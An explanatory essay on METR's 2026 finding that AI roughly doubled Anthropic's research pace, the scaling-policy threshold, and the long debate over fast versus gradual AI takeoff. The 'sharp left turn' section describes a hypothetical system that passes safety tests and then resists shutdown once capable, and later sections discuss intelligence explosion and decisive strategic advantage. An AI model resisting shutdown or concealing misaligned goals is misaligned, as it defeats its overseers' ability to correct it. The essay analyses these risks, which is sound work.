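An evaluator's reasons for agreeing with a company also matter. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, supported that conclusion.

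### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far more access when it assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in work published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

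The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth rate since October 2025 with the rate before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
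| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

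METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Adding other companies' models to the index can also change Anthropic's own scores.

The benchmark data alone therefore support some acceleration much better than a doubling. Most of the team settled on "about twice" after seeing other evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched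 his own.

METR was free to disclose that evidence was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement. Several facts bear on how far to trust that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to be a product of its expectations.

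The result covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a person can easily grade. AP (2026) left out this restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists overfitting to benchmarks among METR's reasons the estimate might be too high.

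### AI-assisted research as the cause

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, it had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about that share. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

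The interviews suggest that AI could help researchers test more ideas. One researcher used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tries far more of them. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although staff described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

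Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Suppose progress comes from better algorithms, which improve at rate a, and from more training compute, which grows at rate c. If total progress doubles while compute keeps its old pace, the new rate for algorithms is

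$$a' = 2(a + c) - c = 2a + c, \qquad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

Algorithms then have to improve 2.5 times as fast if c is half of a, and three times as fast if the two are equal. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI does not supply. If labour and experiments matter equally, and progress depends on the square root of each, labour has to increase by the square of Cotra's range, which is four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that labour has to increase about ten times, though this figure is very uncertain.

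In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This matches Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, because staff answered by choosing an emoji. METR gave the polls little weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for leaving out basic facts, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent on it. Code output is also a weak measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

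*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI tokens by about 900% from July to November, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. This is evidence against the claim that AI doubled Anthropic's progress, because OpenAI's models are not far behind and it should have seen a large effect too. The objection is fair against the idea that AI helps mainly by increasing the number of experiments. It is weaker against AI assistance in general, because AI can help researchers choose and design better experiments even when a fixed supply of chips limits how many they can run.

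### A late gain from reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist questions whether the acceleration needs a new cause, since it may be the boost that OpenAI got from reinforcement learning in 2024, arriving later at Anthropic. Anthropic's speed-up also appears in the ordinary Epoch index, without any internal models. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after its own speed-up it could catch up and take the lead.

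The argument is persuasive because progress in the industry's best score did not speed up twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning doubled the pace and AI assistance doubled it again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024.

Totals can mislead in a similar way, because their growth rate can rise even if no company speeds up. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the combined rate moves towards ten as Anthropic's share grows.

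METR and nostalgebraist partly agree. A late start with reinforcement learning would be one of the non-AI factors that METR thinks contributed to fast progress in late 2025. It is also compatible with steady growth in training compute, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total. They differ over why progress was still fast a year later. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each stage of training, which bears directly on this question, but the public can't see that breakdown. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, which is evidence against reinforcement learning being the whole explanation.

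Future models' scores should help show whether reinforcement learning or AI assistance sped up Anthropic's progress. If reinforcement learning gave a single boost, scores should keep rising at the new rate or more slowly. If AI assistance is responsible and keeps improving, they should start rising even faster.

### A one-off jump with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was so much stronger than the Opus models around it that it could account for much of the apparent speed-up. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores from unreleased models count against that argument, because including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

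There may still have been a jump. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The invented figures below show why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. They are based on an old pace of 15 points a year and an eight-point jump five months after October 2025.

| Months after October 2025 | Points gained with a steady 1.9-fold speed-up | Points gained with a jump, then a 1.63-fold speed-up |
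|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| 12 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 24 | 57.0 | 53.0 |

The columns differ by no more than about eight points, and on most dates by much less. A single model's score can easily be off by three points.

dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. There are problems with any such fit. The Opus models have been gaining 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic trains them on Mythos's outputs. They cannot keep that up for long without overtaking Mythos, so one of the two lines has to change. dprkay also allows that the pattern may be noise.

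A jump with no lasting change of pace fits the evidence worst of these accounts. Reinforcement learning explains the start of the speed-up well, and AI assistance plausibly explains why it continued. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence needed to judge how much each contributed.

### An early-warning threshold

The exact figure matters because Anthropic has made a promise that depends on it. According to Cotra, the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions:

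1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

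METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's later assessment, concludes that Anthropic has now crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic moved closer to this view in the autumn, when it wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in an S-1, which gives the sentence more weight than it would have in a blog post, though fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk.

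Benchmark trends are too imprecise to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2. If METR's interval for October is read as a rough probability distribution, the chance that AECI was growing more than twice as fast as before is around 40%. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, the ratio is too high for applying the policy. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the evidence is conclusive, so METR's "plausible" is a better guide to action than the statement that the company was below 2. Outsiders learned how close the ratio was to 2 about three months after the public report.

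Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should also want to see METR's full report. That would let people other than Anthropic and its chosen evaluator judge the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors.

### Charts and rumours

A developer's chart can reveal progress that no outsider could measure, because it can include unreleased models. Outsiders can test the released models in the chart, so reporting a false score for one of those is risky, but they can't check the scores of unreleased models.

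A single point on a chart can easily look like a leap, as in the chart Anthropic published in December 2026. 机器之心 described the November internal model as a marked jump over Fable 5.2. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives their AECI scores as 186.3 and 179.4, a gap about as large as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In the same thread, Aaron Staley calculated that a model continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached 185 by mid-November. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point gap is just under three months of progress. The chart is therefore good evidence that Anthropic kept up its fast pace, but poor evidence of another break in the trend.

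A rumour can be right about what a lab is working on and still be useless for judging how important the work is. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which sources linked to solving school-level mathematics. Reuters could not verify what the system could do. In July 2024, it reported that the project had become Strawberry, an effort to improve reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The rumour had been about a real line of research, ten months before the release, but outsiders could not have used it to work out how capable o1 would be or to distinguish it from the many rumours that lead nowhere.

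## Whether one project could leap far ahead of the trend

The leads described so far amount to months of ordinary progress. According to an older argument, a single system could go from narrow to broad ability too fast for its makers or their rivals to respond. This is known as a fast takeoff, or "foom". The economist Robin Hanson asks whether one small system could come to outperform the rest of the world combined, across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. A company that led every benchmark by a year would still fall far short of that standard.

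### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating this in 2008. As Yudkowsky recalls, Hanson thought that a system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies. On this view, one laboratory could not get far ahead because it would depend on other companies' components.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one project could leap far ahead. The program used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, and it played better than its predecessors with a simpler design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any system redesigning itself. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed world that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo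 was not a general AI.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool like the many that computer science already had, such as methods for sorting lists. Each is superhuman at certain tasks, but programmers still solve most problems by combining many tools, and the main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. The team that found the last simple tool needed would leap ahead only if a few such tools were enough for almost all work, which Hanson doubted.

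Hanson's reply holds up well for AlphaGo Zero itself. The program's rating rose smoothly, and an earlier version that learned from human games was only 327 points weaker. Even AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 was less of a shock than people remember, since forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open gave it a 65% chance the day before the match.

Language models have since provided evidence against both positions. One network now does many kinds of work that seemed to require a large collection of specialised parts. But it learned to do so from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Hanson also estimated in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

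### Christiano's gradual alternative

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even this "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

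Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. If a company could raise enough money to train a system able to take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier. It would have trained a system that merely transformed the economy, and made huge profits.

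In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano published Yudkowsky's section-by-section comments on the essay and a conversation between them. Yudkowsky largely accepted the first step and rejected the second. He argued that an earlier system could contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights and have far less than 95% of the effect. He also argued that laws and bureaucracy would limit the effect of weaker systems. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if most of the delay comes after the design. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe.

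### Chimpanzees and humans

The main precedent for a leap in general ability is human evolution, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, notes that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have the same main structures, with no special engineering module that explains the moon landings. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet an enormous gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards.

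Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for general usefulness. A trait under selection can change gradually while a trait that is not under selection changes abruptly. Chimpanzees are poor engineers partly because evolution did not select them for engineering. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they would make the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee as useful as they could.

Yudkowsky thought this missed what the precedent shows. Natural selection turned an ape into a human by adding fairly few genes, so some modest design changes must greatly widen what a mind can do. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but a much weaker guide to how suddenly developers would find one, or whether only one developer would. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

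Hanson attributes the human leap to culture, which let people accumulate knowledge, and thinks this gain can happen only once. If so, AI systems have already received much of it from their training text. The book's supplement concedes that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because models had some knowledge of both from the start.

The supplement also compares the growth of AI models with that of brains. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times as many. This is equivalent to repeating the size increase from chimpanzee to human brains five or six times. Abilities improved greatly over that range, but no developer gained a large lead over all the others. Parameters and brain volume are only loosely comparable, so this is mild evidence against one project leaping ahead through size alone.

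### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) makes a version of the argument that concerns safety as much as speed. Soares expects that some system will eventually begin to work very well far outside its training conditions. It could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice in its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without evolving for rocketry. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and does not think it requires a system that improves itself.

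The danger is that the system's good behaviour would not generalise along with its abilities. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so they all push a system towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers want. People, for example, evolved appetites that led them to reproduce, but once they could reason well enough, they invented condoms and could satisfy those appetites without reproducing. Soares imagines a company whose system lets operators remove it from every practice game but resists being shut down once it becomes generally capable. The earlier safety tests would have given no warning.

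The transfer experiments give limited support to the idea of a single pool of competence. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over strongly between some skills and hardly at all between others, whereas a single pool should produce gains almost everywhere. Claude Mythos Preview's leap in cybersecurity fits the idea better, because Anthropic attributed it to general improvement. On safety, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews the opposite claim, that good behaviour generalises further than ability. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the systems, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

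### A missing component

A system might also leap ahead when its developers add the last component it needs. The book's supplement suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates, and says there could be a dozen others.

Suppose a worker needs six abilities, and its output is the product of its scores on them. An AI system scores 90% on five of them and 10% on memory, so its output is 6% of the maximum. If one laboratory raises memory to 90% in a single step, output jumps to 53%, although most of the system is unchanged.

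Gradualists reply that customers would already pay for the incomplete system, perhaps with people keeping notes for it. Its weak memory would be obvious, and companies would invest in fixing it. If several companies raised memory to 20%, then 40%, then 70%, output would rise to 12%, then 24%, then 41%.

Yudkowsky objected that nearly complete inventions often earn almost nothing. No company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon has a tenth of its market value, and no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. These are fair examples, but both come from markets where users benefit from using the same service as other users. As Christiano expected, OpenAI and Anthropic already earn huge revenues from AI systems that still have large gaps in their abilities.

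Christiano also argued that past AI applications owed relatively little to single insights. Patel and Han's work on pretraining is consistent with this, since better text contributed more than better training recipes. Collecting and filtering text is closer to the patient, detailed work that Hanson emphasised than to a single insight. However, a history of small contributions does not rule out a large one later. Yudkowsky named the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an insight that mattered.

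### A threshold of self-improvement

The most far-reaching argument concerns a system that improves itself. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from I. J. Good's idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a smarter one, which could design a smarter one still. The outcome then depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases k new ones on average. Starting with a million neutrons, a pile with k = 0.999 has about 45 left after 10,000 generations, while a pile with k = 1.001 has about 22 billion. The physics is almost identical in both piles, so a smooth change in the cause can produce completely different results once it crosses a threshold, in this case k = 1.

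Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes this analogy from the atomic bomb's leap in explosive power, with which it is easily confused. The argument about self-improvement relies on a single nuclear pile going from inert to reactive. The bomb raised the strength of the best explosive from less than twice that of TNT in 1940 to 4,500 times in 1945.

Christiano answered that an AI system that is mediocre at improving itself would come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the mediocre stage might last only a month, or even an hour.

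The length of that stage depends on how long each round of improvement takes. The nuclear comparison may be misleading here, because a neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a large training run takes three or four months. If every round lasted four months and brought 1.2 times the improvement of the one before, the improvement per round would take about 15 months to double. An AI system that could improve itself without a new training run would get through the rounds far faster, which is the case Yudkowsky fears most.

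### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for precedents outside AI. The researchers gathered suspected cases of sudden progress from their own knowledge, searches and other people, and found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

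| Size of jump | All jumps | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 14 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the 14 large robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

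About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of progress in the average trend. However, AI Impacts had picked trends in which it expected jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in a given year, or 1% in a decade.

The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the curve researchers fit. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

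Some of the patterns support Christiano's view. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. Many of these features were not what the product was mainly for. The builders of the Paris Gun, for instance, wanted to frighten a distant city, and the gun set an altitude record as a side effect. Sudden change may be rarer in the qualities that people are working hardest to improve, though Grace had not tested this directly.

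The transatlantic flight, on the other hand, is a real case of a missing component. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Planes lacked the range until 1919, and the wait made the jump larger because they kept getting faster in the meantime. The plane that made the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liners. An AI system could similarly build up strengths that have little effect until its makers remove one weakness. However, anyone who tracked the speed and range of planes could have seen the 1919 jump coming.

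The study included two measures of AI, chess ratings and accuracy at labelling images, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. This is only weakly reassuring, because ten years is a very long time in AI. The study also measured records rather than leads over rivals. A huge jump in one measure did not bring lasting power to the owners of the first Atlantic cable, which worked for only about a month, or of the Great Eastern, which ran at a loss for years.

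### How close developers have stayed

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard.

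Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by at least two to one. But the test was not very demanding. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and neither model solved the sixth. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but two rival models solved the same five problems at about the same time, which is closer to how he expected it to happen.

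Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows more changes of pace than isolated leaps. Reasoning models started a steeper trend across the industry. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and the lead passed from one to the other. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI was reportedly finishing a similar model.

Shared ideas help keep developers close. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) considers a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public discoveries. Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 10 ideas a year, which is a three-year lead. Public progress then speeds up, and in the next year the leader gains 100 ideas and the rival gains 90. The gap widens to 40 ideas, but at its new pace the rival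 could close it in just over five months.

The result reverses if secrecy keeps the rival from speeding up too. If the leader speeds up to 100 ideas a year and the rival stays at 10, the gap after a year is 120 ideas, or 12 years at the rival's pace. Whether developers keep publishing, hiring from one another and studying one another's products may therefore matter as much as how fast the leader moves. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, partly to avoid helping competitors, which is a small step toward secrecy. Outsiders also see few unreleased models, so the public record could miss a lead that had recently begun to grow.

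### Shorter timelines and a self-reinforcing acceleration

AI systems now contribute to their own development. METR's best guess is that AI caused most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. AI is already in a stage of mediocre self-improvement, which has lasted longer than the month Yudkowsky suggested. This doesn't imply that self-improvement will lead to runaway acceleration.

Davidson separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's findings. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they had thought. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people, even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson calls this an intelligence explosion. The first could be true without the second, because automated research might progress at a fast but steady rate.

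Whether there is an explosion depends on a loop with three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In a simplified version, the strength of the loop is

$$k = a \times b \times c$$

where a is the percentage increase in labour from one extra point of capability, b is the percentage increase in effort from 1% more labour, and c is the number of points that 1% more effort produces. Suppose a = 10, b = 0.5 and c = 0.16. Then k is 0.8, so each round adds less than the last and one initial point leads to five in total. If labour can do more without extra computing power, so that b is 0.75, k becomes 1.2 and every round adds more than the one before.

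Davidson finds METR's evidence most informative about the link from capability to labour. Research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown a great deal while capability rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. The middle link, from labour to progress, is less certain. Progress doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. Chips could still limit the speed-up once progress reaches several times today's pace. In the first version, six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the same evidence "rules out" strong bottlenecks, so the later version makes a weaker claim.

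The argument keeps some force even if AI did not cause the acceleration. If effort grew less than METR thinks, each unit of effort must have produced more progress, which strengthens the last link in the argument, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew unusually fast. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

Even an explosion would not necessarily favour one company, because rivals could go through it too. But it could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability, even if every company stayed on the same trend. Suppose two companies follow the same curve three months apart. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is 1.8 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to two weeks, the same three months make it about 90 times as capable.

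Gradual progress can therefore still be too fast for anyone to respond. An earlier model of Davidson's predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the one before.

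### What would count against each view

Christiano's forecast is the easiest to check. It fails if world output doubles within one year before it has doubled over a complete four-year period. If the four-year doubling comes first, that would count against Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that it would not. Neither has happened, and Yudkowsky expects growth figures to look ordinary until the last moment.

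Both men also looked for earlier signs. Christiano wrote that an Olympiad gold would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In an exchange with Christiano in November 2021, a few months before that post, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view if the result held up. A couple of weeks before that exchange, Yudkowsky had noted a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour.

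In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he would change his mind if large single innovations greatly improved a system's performance, or if researchers found important differences in design between human and other primate brains. He also suggests tracking how fast machines take over American jobs.

Soares is less specific about what would change his mind. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, as could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify those levels and hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He also admits that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He may be describing the danger accurately, but several more years of gradual progress would do little to show whether he is right.

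The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says the book's main argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI that surpasses people slowly would be just as deadly, and they use the possibility of a leap mainly as a reason to act early.
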